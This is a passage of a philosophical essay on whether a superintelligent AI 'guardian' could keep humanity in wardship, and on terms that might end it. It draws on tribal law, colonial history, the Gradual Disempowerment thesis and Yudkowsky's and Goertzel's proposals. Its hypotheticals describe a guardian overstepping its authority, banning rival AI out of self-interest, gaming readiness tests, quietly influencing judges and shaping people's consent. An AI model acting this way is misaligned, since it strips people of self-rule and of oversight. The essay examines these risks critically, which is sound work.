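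The domain would have to include the right to make mistakes. Suppose a town wants to keep its old harbour, and the guardian calculates that moving it would save £40 million and two lives over thirty years. If the guardian may move the harbour anyway, the town is free to make only correct decisions. Letting the guardian publish its calculation would be reasonable. But if it advised on every vote and was always right, the town might soon vote as it was told. People might therefore want a rule that the guardian gives advice only when they ask for it or when lives are in danger.

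Letting people make their own mistakes is harder to defend when those mistakes harm someone else inside the domain. Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children were excluded, sued. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her case, because deciding who belongs is central to a tribe's self-government. Some people admire the ruling for respecting the tribe, while others think it left Martinez unprotected. An AI guardian would face many such cases. If it intervened for every woman whose community treated her unfairly, it would be running family law within a few years, but if it could never intervene, bullies would be protected too. One compromise is to allow intervention in any domain, but only for a short list of wrongs such as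 killing, slavery and locking people in.

### Dangers that cross the border

Nobody has a good claim to reserve the making of new pathogens, because an escaped virus could kill people who had no part in the decision. Such a subject could be handled as military activity is in Åland, with a restriction that covers only the danger and doesn't affect other matters such as schools. The islands have been demilitarised since 1856, when European powers agreed that Russia, which then ruled them, must not fortify them. Finland may not base troops there, and a Russian consulate has had the right to check since 1940.

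New AI would be the hardest case. A rival superintelligence built in someone's home could endanger every person and every AI, so the guardian would have a strong reason to ban AI development in the domain. It would also have a strong self-interest in a ban, because a new AI might be the only thing that could enforce the domain's borders against the guardian. A ban would therefore protect people while keeping them dependent. It would also be hard to enforce, since computers that can train an AI also run hospitals and forecast the weather. The least intrusive approach might be to count and track the most powerful chips as they enter the domain and inspect nothing else. This would fail if people learned to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, and the guardian would probably then ask to inspect the domain itself.

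A fair rule would at least require the AI to ask before intervening. It might have to show a body it did not control that a danger was serious, probable, hard to reverse and likely to reach outsiders, and then use the mildest measure that would stop it. The *Lone Wolf* decision shows the risk of looser wording, since the Court cited only a possible emergency and did not say that one had happened.

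### What a domain would need

A right is of little use without the means to exercise it. In *Winans*, the court held that the Yakama's right to fish also allowed them to cross private land to reach the river and to put up sheds to dry their catch. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court reasoned similarly that when tribes in Montana kept land for farming, they also kept enough river water to farm it. Humans who reserved the right to govern a territory would likewise need energy, materials, medicine and computers, but if Nesov is right, resources may be what AIs would be most reluctant to give them.

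How a domain gets its resources also matters. Finland pays Åland a fixed share of its state revenue, a little under half of one per cent, so Åland does not have to ask each year. American tribes depend much more on what Congress decides to spend. A domain that had to ask the guardian for electricity every year would be careful not to displease it. People would be safer if they owned power stations they could repair themselves, even if these worked less well than the guardian's.

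Each person would also need a way to leave. Some people would rather live under the guardian, with its medicine and longer lives, than among neighbours who had voted to do without them. From 2021 Britain let many Hong Kong residents move there, and well over 100,000 did. This did not save Hong Kong's autonomy, but it gave individuals a way out when the treaty protecting that autonomy failed. Permission to leave is not enough. A twenty-year-old woman raised in a village that refuses all contact with AI also has to know that another life exists, have somewhere to go and be able to return if she hates it. Somebody has to tell her, and if the guardian is responsible for that, it has a reason to talk to every child in the domain.

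The right to leave might also empty the domain. If the guardian could cure ageing and the village council refused the cure, the only people left in fifty years might be those who could not bear to go. That would not violate anyone's rights, as long as they chose freely. But it would mean that most residents, given a fair choice, had preferred the cure to self-rule, and people who think self-rule is essential to a good life would have to explain why so many gave it up.

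### Wild animals as a sovereign people

Humans already live beside communities of animals far less intelligent than they are. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that people should treat these animals according to how they live with humans. Dogs and cows, bred to depend on humans, should be fellow citizens. Foxes and pigeons that live in cities but belong to no one should be residents, with fewer rights and duties than citizens. Wild animals should be sovereign in their own territories, where humans may not settle, take land, or run the animals' lives.

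Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animal communities can be sovereign even though they have no governments and no idea what sovereignty is. In their view, sovereignty is meant to protect a community's way of life from stronger outsiders, and a community deserves it if it can cope with the challenges it normally meets. Salmon find food, avoid most predators and return to the right river to breed. A biologist is not entitled to manage every stream just because she knows far more than any salmon about the parasites that kill them. This view sets a threshold of competence for communities, and most human societies would meet it easily.

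Under these principles, humans could still help wild animals in ways that don't put humans in charge of how the animals live, such as deflecting a meteor heading for a forest or rescuing a deer from the ice. Humans should also reroute roads or build crossings where traffic kills wildlife, since the people who benefit from driving ought to bear some of the burden. A superintelligence that followed the same principles would stop an asteroid, keep its factories' waste heat out of the human climate, and otherwise leave humans alone.

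The philosopher Oscar Horta objects that most wild animals do not cope at all. A cod may lay millions of eggs, and nearly all the young that hatch die soon afterwards, often painfully. If a human country lost almost all its children, nobody would cite its sovereignty as a reason to do nothing. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that ending predation and hunger would mean turning nature into a zoo. Their answer may be right about cod, but Horta's objection is harder to answer in the human case, because about five million children under five die every year and a superintelligence could probably save nearly all of them.

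Unlike animals in a nature reserve, people can consent to outside help. An AI guardian could offer vaccines at the border of a self-governing human area and let parents decide, which would save most of the children without overruling anyone. It would still have to decide what to do when parents refused. Consent also exposes the weakest part of the comparison with nature reserves. Humans alone decide which forests to protect and where to build roads, and they usually move the boundary when they want the timber badly enough.

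### Three ways the boundary could move

Rost identifies three ways a superior power's mandate grows even if it is strictly limited at first, and he proposes a remedy for each.

People may voluntarily hand over more control. A parliament that sees the AI run the ports superbly might add the railways, then the hospitals. Each vote would be democratic, but after thirty of them people would have little left under their control. Åland's voters gave up some control this way when they chose to join the European Union along with Finland, which moved decisions on subjects such as farming to Brussels. Rost proposes a constitution that makes such transfers difficult. Åland's two-thirds rule is an example, although it would not stop a people that was nearly unanimous. A ten-year limit on each transfer would be better for the next generation, which did not vote for it.

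A crisis may lead the guardian to intervene in a domain reserved for humans. In a pandemic, it might take control of a city's hospitals without authority and save a million lives. Hardly anyone would want to punish it, and the next intervention would be easier. Rost proposes that people agree on emergency rules beforehand. The rules would have to specify who declares an emergency and when it ends, because the guardian could otherwise present any intervention as an emergency measure, much as Beijing described its intervention in Hong Kong as the restoration of order.

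Finally, subjects are connected. What children learn at school affects how they vote, their votes affect safety rules, and safety rules affect everyone's neighbours. A guardian that could trace these connections better than any human would find that more and more of the domain affected its own responsibilities, and it might be right each time. The Court said in 1923 that a domain's contents depend on how relations develop, and relations with a superintelligence would develop quickly. A rule that reserved schools by name would therefore last longer than one that reserved "whatever affects only humans".

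Rost's remedy for blurred boundaries is an independent judge who can enforce them. The European Union has a court that can strike down laws that exceed the Union's powers, but it also gives national parliaments a weaker check. If enough parliaments object that a proposed EU law concerns something they should decide for themselves, the European Commission has to review the proposal but may go ahead anyway, so a right to object is no substitute for a binding ruling. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about strikes and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but insisted that it did so because governments did not support it, not because the parliaments were right.

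An independent judge of disputes between humans and a superintelligence would be hard to find. Human judges might not understand the guardian's evidence that a danger was crossing the border, and an AI judge might favour the other AI. A mixed panel could help if humans kept control of the subject in a tie. Under a simpler protection, modelled on *McGirt*, the guardian could enlarge its powers only by open announcement, never by gradual practice. People would then at least find out while they could still object.

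Rost also thinks the AI's better performance should not settle the question, because communities may value governing themselves even when someone else would govern them better. He admits that this principle needs enforcing against an agent that can always show that it would do more good with more power.

### Self-rule by permission

An obvious objection is that none of this would be self-rule. A superintelligence that could cancel the domain at any moment would still dominate people in the republican sense, even if it chose not to cancel it. The farmer has a right to his path because a court will make the neighbour unlock the gate. If the neighbour owned the court and the police, the farmer could cross the field only with the neighbour's permission, and he would have no way to enforce his deed.

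One reply is that most self-governing communities already live under or beside a stronger power. Towns govern themselves under national law. Denmark, a sovereign state, could not have stopped the German army in 1940, but few people conclude that Danes were not governing themselves in 1939. If self-rule required the strength to defeat every possible intruder, hardly any community in history would have had it.

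The reply correctly shows that people need not be the strongest party to govern themselves. But Denmark lived among several powers that were wary of one another, and its neighbours had something to lose by attacking. Åland's people elect a member of Finland's parliament, and members of American tribes vote in American elections, so these weaker communities also have some say in national government. People under a single superintelligence would have no rival power to turn to and no vote in its decisions. For the reply to work, they would need a rival power, a vote or both, perhaps through several guardians that were each bound to defend the domain against the others.

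Even without enforcement, it would matter somewhat whether people had reserved their powers when they handed over the rest or the guardian had granted them as a kindness. Taking reserved powers would break an agreement, and everyone would know it, while withdrawing granted ones would only be a change of mind. A guardian that cared about keeping its word might therefore be less willing to take reserved powers. The tribes had little besides such an agreement to rely on for most of a century, but they eventually won a case based on it.

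But a domain could also continue to exist formally after people had lost the power to govern it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how an AI would weigh people's ability to override it, describes the extreme case, in which humans formally keep a veto but can never use it. Their welfare might not suffer at all, so a guardian that measured only welfare would detect no problem. To find out whether a domain was real, people would have to look for times when they refused the guardian something it badly wanted there and it gave way. Even that would not be proof. In 2003 hundreds of thousands of people marched in Hong Kong against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it, but Beijing imposed its own national security law in 2020.

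## How temporary wardship becomes permanent

Hardening is the process by which a wardship meant to be temporary becomes permanent. It can happen without anyone deciding to keep people in wardship. Philosophers described it long before AI existed, while thinking about priests, officials and kings.

### Comfortable minors

In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Immanuel Kant compared most adults to legal minors and blamed them for it, because they had enough understanding to run their own lives but lacked the courage to use it. He thought they stayed that way because it was comfortable to have a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) adds "a machine that proves for me" to this list. Kant wrote that the guardians who take over their supervision stop them from taking a step alone, then warn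 them how dangerous walking is. He answered that people would learn to walk after a few falls, which is less reassuring if one of the mistakes could be an engineered pandemic.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a vast, mild government that looked after its citizens' pleasures and managed their main concerns. It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them "in perpetual childhood". He expected the citizens to keep voting and to console themselves with the thought that they had chosen their own guardians. He doubted that people who no longer ran their own affairs could choose their rulers well.

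John Stuart Mill came closest to describing rule by a benevolent superintelligence. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings would grow up under such rule. He argued that people who cannot affect public business stop thinking about it. This creates a problem for Mill's own defence of despotism over peoples he considered immature, because even a despot who sincerely meant to improve his subjects might make them too passive to do without him.

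### Skills that nobody uses

The most direct evidence on whether AI assistance weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a flexible camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

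*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of them improved and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but their results after it was removed showed no clear difference from those before it was introduced.

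Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once the AI is gone. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that, among six doctors, training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies.

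These doctors all still did colonoscopies themselves, but if an AI guardian did every operation, the last human surgeon would eventually retire and nobody would have surgical skills to recover. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions delegate to AI because human deliberation is slow, people then lose their abilities and can no longer contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. The Polish study gives some support for the loss of abilities, but neither study shows that the loss is irreversible.

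### Wards who like it there

People who could still leave might not want to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides early evidence of how willingly some people defer to AI. The researchers used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgements borrowed from Claude, or acting in ways that did not reflect the user's own values.

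Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Others sent their partners messages Claude had written, word for word, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

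Users approved of the risky conversations more often than average ones, except where they had visibly acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the risky share grew, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell why. Claude may have changed, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

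The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone became more dependent over time. It also mostly measures risk rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference or loss of skill as disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost little. But the study does show that some people enjoy having an AI decide for them, so a guardian that judged itself by its wards' approval might see no reason to encourage independence. Locke's grown children, who did not want to leave their father's rule, may have been in a similar position.

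### Everyone gains from continuing

Human guardians often profit from keeping their role, like the Roman guardians who kept a real veto because they stood to inherit from their wards. An AI guardian might want nothing for itself, but the companies that supplied its computers and the officials who worked with it would still gain from its rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that such ordinary incentives could cause humanity to lose its influence permanently, even if no AI tried to seize power.

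"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for people is easy to overlook because no modern society has been without it. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position.

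Temporary wardship can become permanent without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses customers to a faster one, and a country that keeps human generals fears one that has replaced them with AI. Students stop training for work that AI will soon do, which makes replacing human workers more attractive. Remedies can also shift the problem from the economy to the state. If the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people will not go hungry when they lose their jobs, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates for citizens, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more people lose by following a rule, the more reason they have to evade it.

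*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical online post, guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Its author thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could turn out very well, since humans are selfish and often incompetent, and asks why people could not deal with the problems as they appear. They could, but only if they noticed the problems while their institutions still worked.

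The philosopher Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse and never lead people to resist, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. He expects conflict to begin early, because people will react to what they think AI is about to do. This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but it does not show that the resisters would win. A kind guardian would probably also provoke less resistance than the AI in these scenarios, because people have less reason to fight something that helps them.

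### Results that nobody has understood

A guardian could also rebuild the world so that nobody else could run it. Mathematicians faced a mild form of this problem in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI released an AI proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Gamburd recounts that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It came as a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When he wrote his essay soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole text, but the institute was already considering announcing that the problem had "apparently been settled".

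Gamburd distinguishes a certificate, which establishes that a theorem is true, from a demonstration, which shows a person why. In 1976 a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases for the four-colour theorem, but people had devised the strategy and understood it. In August 2026 two mathematicians made progress on the Navier–Stokes problem with AI assistance, and one of them explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd expects later AI proofs to be too long and strange for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because the checker rewards correctness and not clarity.

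He fears a twilight of the Enlightenment, in which mathematicians accept theorems as medieval laypeople accepted doctrine from priests. Mathematicians already rely every day on results they have not checked, but Gamburd replies that any trained person could check them, unlike an unreadable proof. For him, the turning point comes when journals and prize committees accept such a proof, not when a machine produces one, and mathematicians still decide what to accept.

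The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. A country under an AI guardian could similarly refuse any new design for its power grid until human engineers had explained it to other engineers. This would delay improvements, and the other engineers would have to ask questions, because an engineer could memorise an explanation that an AI had written.

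Mathematics is an unusually easy case because people can trust a proof checker without trusting the AI that wrote the proof. No program can certify that a treaty is wise. People also don't become dependent on an AI just because it proved a theorem they haven't read. But if a guardian had spent thirty years improving the electrical grid in ways that only it understood, people who dismissed the guardian might soon have no electricity, however skilled and eager for independence they were.

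### How long a guardian would need people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model when AI's dependence on people would favour AI that helps them. Families of AI systems compete for computing power. Each copy either spends some of its resources on helping people or uses them all to make more copies. Occasionally a failure, such as an energy shortage or a fault in shared software, hits a whole family at once, and people decide which copies to restore. Helping slows copying in normal times, but if people favour the helpful copies, it makes those copies more likely to be restored after a failure.

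If people always choose correctly and offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that competition favours is

helpful share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

within the limits of 0 and 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each training cycle and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. The last quantity, *a*, is the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it.

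Suppose that *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%. If the AI cannot restore itself, competition favours helping 20% of the time. That figure drops to about 10% when the AI is a tenth as good as people at restoring itself, and to zero when it is roughly a fifth as good. The AI can therefore stop gaining from helping while people are still five times better at repairing it than it is. With the same numbers, even an AI that could not restore itself would gain nothing by helping unless people chose correctly more than about 86% of the time.

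Lo and Zhao show that these conditions can disappear even if the technology doesn't change. As the number of AIs grows, people may have too little help to give each one. People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. If people instead force AIs to behave well, the good behaviour fades after the controls end unless something still rewards it.

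The model's numbers are illustrative, and its AIs do not care about anyone. A guardian that cared about people and copied itself faithfully could keep helping them without reward. The model is more useful as a warning that the guardian's goodwill might become people's only protection long before it could manage entirely without them.

### How earlier wards got free

Wardship does not always become permanent. Most children leave it, and so did wives under coverture and the peoples of nearly all the large colonial empires. Adults under court guardianship rarely leave, partly because many of them have a real incapacity. Most of the groups that left had been wrongly deemed incapable. These examples also leave out peoples who died out under colonial rule.

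Some wards freed themselves by force. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791, and in 1804 they founded Haiti after defeating an army that yellow fever had weakened. A superintelligence would have no soldiers who could fall ill, desert or refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues think even a human government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it became serious. A revolt would be more likely to succeed before the guardian controlled the weapons and the power supply.

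Others became so useful that their demands were hard to refuse. About 180,000 Black men, many of them formerly enslaved, served in the Union army during the American Civil War, which made it harder to deny them freedom and citizenship. Humans would lose this leverage as AI learned to do without their labour. They might still be able to bargain with their consent if the guardian wanted its rule to be legitimate. Gamburd thinks mathematicians have this kind of power over AI companies, which want the profession to recognise their results. But companies need that recognition for their reputations, and a superintelligence might not need recognition from anyone.

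Outside allies have also helped. Drawing on the historian Pekka Hämäläinen, Gamburd describes how Native American nations kept their power for centuries partly by playing rival empires against one another, as the Haudenosaunee did with the French and the British. After 1815, the nations east of the Mississippi lost this protection because they effectively had only the United States to deal with. Allies could still matter under superintelligence if several AIs remained rivals. But Namibia waited decades for independence even though most of the world's governments supported it, so allies who sympathize but lack power might achieve little.

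Many colonial powers left their colonies partly because ruling them had become too expensive. Britain, deep in debt after the Second World War, gave up India in 1947. People would be unlikely to exhaust a superintelligence in this way, since looking after them might take only a tiny fraction of its resources.

The guardian's conscience is the cause of release most likely to survive, because the guardian here means well. After decades of campaigning, Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to free about 800,000 enslaved people, most in the Caribbean. A large revolt in Jamaica had also just shown how dangerous delay could be. Parliament paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices". The apprenticeships were supposed to be temporary, and campaigners got them ended in 1838, two years early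 for field workers.

Those campaigners could point out that the apprentices were as capable of freedom as anyone else. People might not be able to make that argument to a superintelligence, and its conscience might then lead it to keep them as wards. If it sincerely expected their release to lead to a million deaths, it would let them go only if it cared about their freedom as well as their safety.

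## Terms for a wardship that is meant to end

People who chose to enter wardship could write an ending into the terms, so they would not have to rely only on the guardian's conscience to release them. Two writers on AI described guardians of this kind long before anyone was close to building one.

### Guardians designed to withdraw

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this their volition and distinguished it from what they decide. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B. The AI would look for wishes that humanity's volitions agreed on, and it could override a decision that people's future selves would predictably regret.

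This would make the system a guardian, though Yudkowsky meant the guardianship to last only long enough to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The system would switch to direct voting "when people are grown enough to handle it", meaning when they knew enough, and were wise enough, for their decisions to match their volitions fairly closely. He expected the change to be gradual and to follow from the design without a separate clause. The AI would also replace itself or shut down if people's volition turned out to oppose the whole arrangement.

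Only the AI could calculate whether people had met either condition. If it reported after eighty years that their decisions still fell short of their volitions, nobody could check. The gap between decisions and volitions could also close without anyone becoming wiser, if people came to want only what the AI gave them. An AI that worked as Yudkowsky intended would not cause this, but people would find it hard to tell whether the AI was working that way. He considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted future and answer yes or no, and he would have let the programmers switch the AI off. But these safeguards lasted only until the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, so they could keep people out of a bad wardship but could not help them leave one.

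In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he personally hoped a superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like a law of nature, and vanish "when it is no longer needed". He did not say who would decide when that was. He also thought that programmers had no right to build this hope into the AI, because the choice belonged to humanity. The ending was therefore his guess about what humanity would choose, and nobody could have enforced it.

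The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian with a time limit in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with robots and worldwide surveillance at its disposal. It would prevent dangerous technology while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. Goertzel compares it to a nanny who watches children grow up and then goes away, but its instruction is to "cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years". Unless the second AI answered to people, they would still have a guardian, and a more intelligent one.

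Goertzel calls the 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If people had not solved the hard problems by then, they could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they solved them after twenty years, they would still have to wait out the other 180. He also acknowledges that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

### Six terms and their loopholes

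Even a well-meaning guardian needs strict terms, because it would have a good reason to look for loopholes if it sincerely expected people to die after it left. A father who promised his daughter that she could cycle to school at ten might do the same after watching the traffic.

A fixed end date means the guardian doesn't decide when the wardship ends, just as the age of majority means parents don't decide when their authority ends. The guardian could still defeat the date's purpose by handing control to a successor with the same aims, or by leaving people so unprepared that they soon beg it to return. The date would be more effective if it also ended the guardian's control of power stations and weapons, and if people took over one area of responsibility at a time in the years before it.

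A readiness test is meant to stop people from taking over systems they cannot run, such as a power grid. Its weakness is that the guardian influences both the test and the people taking it. Under conditions like those the League set in 1931, the guardian could supply peace, fair courts and a balanced budget through systems that only it understood. The country would then pass the test but stop meeting its conditions once the guardian left. The guardian could also, in good faith, raise the standard whenever technology became more dangerous. People could write the test in advance and grade it themselves, but it might then omit the danger that mattered most fifty years later.

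With periodic renewal, the wardship lapses unless people vote to continue it. Britain has treated its army in a similar way since 1689, when Parliament began requiring its regular consent to a standing army in peacetime. Parliament has nearly always renewed that consent, and votes on an AI guardian could become just as routine. Even if the guardian didn't rig the votes, people would vote "yes" every time if the hospitals would close the day after a "no". A vote would be a real choice only if "no" started a handover that people could survive.

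The burden of proof matters too. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that authorities who want to restrict adults for their own good must raise the matter themselves and show what harm they expect and how likely it is. He would rather let two people ruin themselves than have one unjustly lose his liberty. Some American courts keep people under guardianship merely because they have failed to prove themselves ready to leave, and Dworkin's rule would prevent a guardian from doing this. But a superintelligence could probably meet any standard that depended on persuasion. It might produce ten thousand pages of true evidence about the dangers of release and nothing about the dangers of staying. People would be harder to mislead if they accepted only proof they could follow, but they might also insist on leaving despite a real danger that the guardian could not explain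 to them.

Dworkin adds that authorities must use the least restrictive way of preventing the harm, even if it is expensive. Human governments can often say they cannot afford a gentler method, but a superintelligence would rarely have that excuse. It might, for example, check every order for synthetic DNA instead of forbidding all work on viruses.

An outside judge would stop the guardian from deciding its own case. The judge would need independent information and some way to enforce a ruling, and the League's Mandates Commission had neither. Even while obeying every order, a superintelligence could influence the judge without bribery, for example by teaching at the judge's law school, choosing which documents the court's researchers found first, or curing the judge's son of leukaemia. People could make such influence harder by choosing judges by lot for short terms and giving them AI advisers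 that the guardian had not built.

Under the other terms alone, people might be unable to manage when the guardian left. A duty to build their abilities would address this weakness, but the guardian could fulfil it only on paper. It could train a million engineers to run a kind of power station that it had already retired, or set them realistic exercises and quietly prevent every serious mistake. Their degrees would then be weak evidence that they could manage alone. A better test would be for them to run a real region for a month without the guardian, starting on a date drawn by lot so that it could not arrange a quiet month. Some people might be hurt in these trials, so a kind guardian would find them hard to allow.

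People could combine these terms. They might set a separate handover date for each subject, starting with schools and ending with pathogens, and allow the guardian one short delay per subject if it proved its case to a judge it had not chosen. Otherwise, control would pass to people. Such a contract could not hold a superintelligence determined to break it. It would work better with an honest but overly cautious guardian, which would have to ask openly for every delay.

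### Approval given afterwards

Dworkin describes parental authority as a wager that the child will later recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls this later acceptance future-oriented consent. A guardian might promise, as a term of the wardship, to restrict people only in ways they would later accept.

A ward can be glad of what a guardian did without consenting to it afterward. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) discusses a man who misses a plane because hoodlums knock him unconscious. The plane later explodes, and he can be glad he missed it and still think the hoodlums wronged him. Chwang therefore takes later consent to mean that someone no longer minds what was done and gives up any claim to compensation. If a guardian cancelled a woman's engagement to a man who later turned violent, she might be very relieved and still say the guardian had no right to interfere.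 A survey that asked wards only whether they were glad would count her as a supporter.

Later consent may not be necessary for every rescue either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses Mill's example of pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge. If the man objects afterwards, the first rescue was still justified as long as the rescuer could not have known he would object, but a second would be wrong. A guardian that followed this rule could act in an emergency but would have to stop once people objected.

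A deeper problem is that the guardian shapes the people who will later judge it. Chwang rules out brainwashing because it produces consent by bypassing a person's reason. If someone brainwashes an adult, we can give more weight to her earlier opinion, but a child brought up in a cult never had one. Ordinary parents also teach their children the values that later lead the children to approve of them. Chwang thinks the difference between the cult and ordinary parents lies in how the approval came about, but he leaves others to draw the exact line. A superintelligence might be able to win approval without bypassing anyone's reason, by choosing which true stories children heard and which friends they made, then letting them reason their way to the conclusion it wanted.

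Suppose a guardian raises children on two islands. On the northern island, it prepares them to take charge at twenty-five by letting them run the ferries and the budget while they are young. They make bad mistakes, and a few drown. On the southern island, it keeps children perfectly safe and teaches them to enjoy being looked after. At forty, 95% of the people on each island approve of how the guardian raised them. The northerners pity the southerners as overgrown children, and the southerners are horrified that the guardian let children drown. The guardian has won Dworkin's wager on both islands, so winning it cannot show which upbringing was better.

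Approval is evidence of a good upbringing only if people would have approved less often of a bad one:

strength of the evidence = P(approval | good upbringing) / P(approval | bad upbringing)

If 95% of southerners would have approved whatever the guardian did to them, the ratio is 1 and their approval is worthless as evidence. If only 19% would have approved of a bad upbringing, the ratio is 5. An outsider could roughly estimate how many would have approved of a bad upbringing by asking people on both islands to judge descriptions of various guardians, including some that had plainly failed their wards. If people approved of every guardian, their approval of their own would be weak evidence that it had raised them well.

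The outsider could also let people try life on the other island for five years and see who stayed. The comparison would need care, because a northerner can get used to being looked after in a week, while a southerner might need years to learn to run a ferry. People trained for both lives would be the fairest witnesses. The islanders' grandparents, who formed their values before the guardian arrived, could give another opinion, though they might just dislike anything new.

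If the evidence were still evenly balanced, one reason to prefer the northern upbringing would be that northerners can choose to be looked after, while southerners cannot easily choose independence. Dworkin thinks people would most readily accept paternalism that preserves and improves their ability to make their own decisions. A southerner could object that this puts the ability to decide above the lives of the children who drowned, and a survey of the survivors could not settle which matters more.

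### The Menominee

Wardship can also end badly when the guardian is eager to leave. The Menominee of Wisconsin owned a large forest and a sawmill, and in 1951 they won $8.5 million from the federal government, mainly for mismanaging them. According to a history published by the Menominee Tribe, they asked Congress to pay each member $1,500 from the award. Senator Arthur Watkins required them to accept "termination", the end of federal supervision and protection, in return. In June 1953 a meeting attended by only about 5% of the tribe voted for it by a show of hands, 169 to 5. Those who took part thought it was the only way to get their money. A later meeting rejected termination unanimously, but President Eisenhower signed it into law on 17 June 1954, and it took effect on 30 April 1961.

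Shirley Daly, in an account published by the Newberry Library, says the government singled out the Menominee to end their guardianship because they had been relatively successful. Herzberg (1978), in *The Menominee Indians*, calls their prosperity "more apparent than real" because it depended on exemptions from taxes and state licensing, which ended with the guardianship. The tribe had run its mill more for jobs than for profit, and had to change this once the mill paid taxes. The state closed the hospital because it did not meet fire standards. The tribe's property went to a company whose shares were held by a voting trust, and members could use their stake only to elect the trustees.

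According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which had supervised it, the tribe had more than $10 million in trust when Congress was considering termination and was close to bankruptcy less than seven years after termination took effect. A development project began selling the tribe's land as lakeside plots. In 1970 members formed a group called DRUMS to stop the sales, and the next year they began a 220-mile march to the state capital. Congress agreed to restore the tribe's status, and President Nixon signed the law on 22 December 1973.

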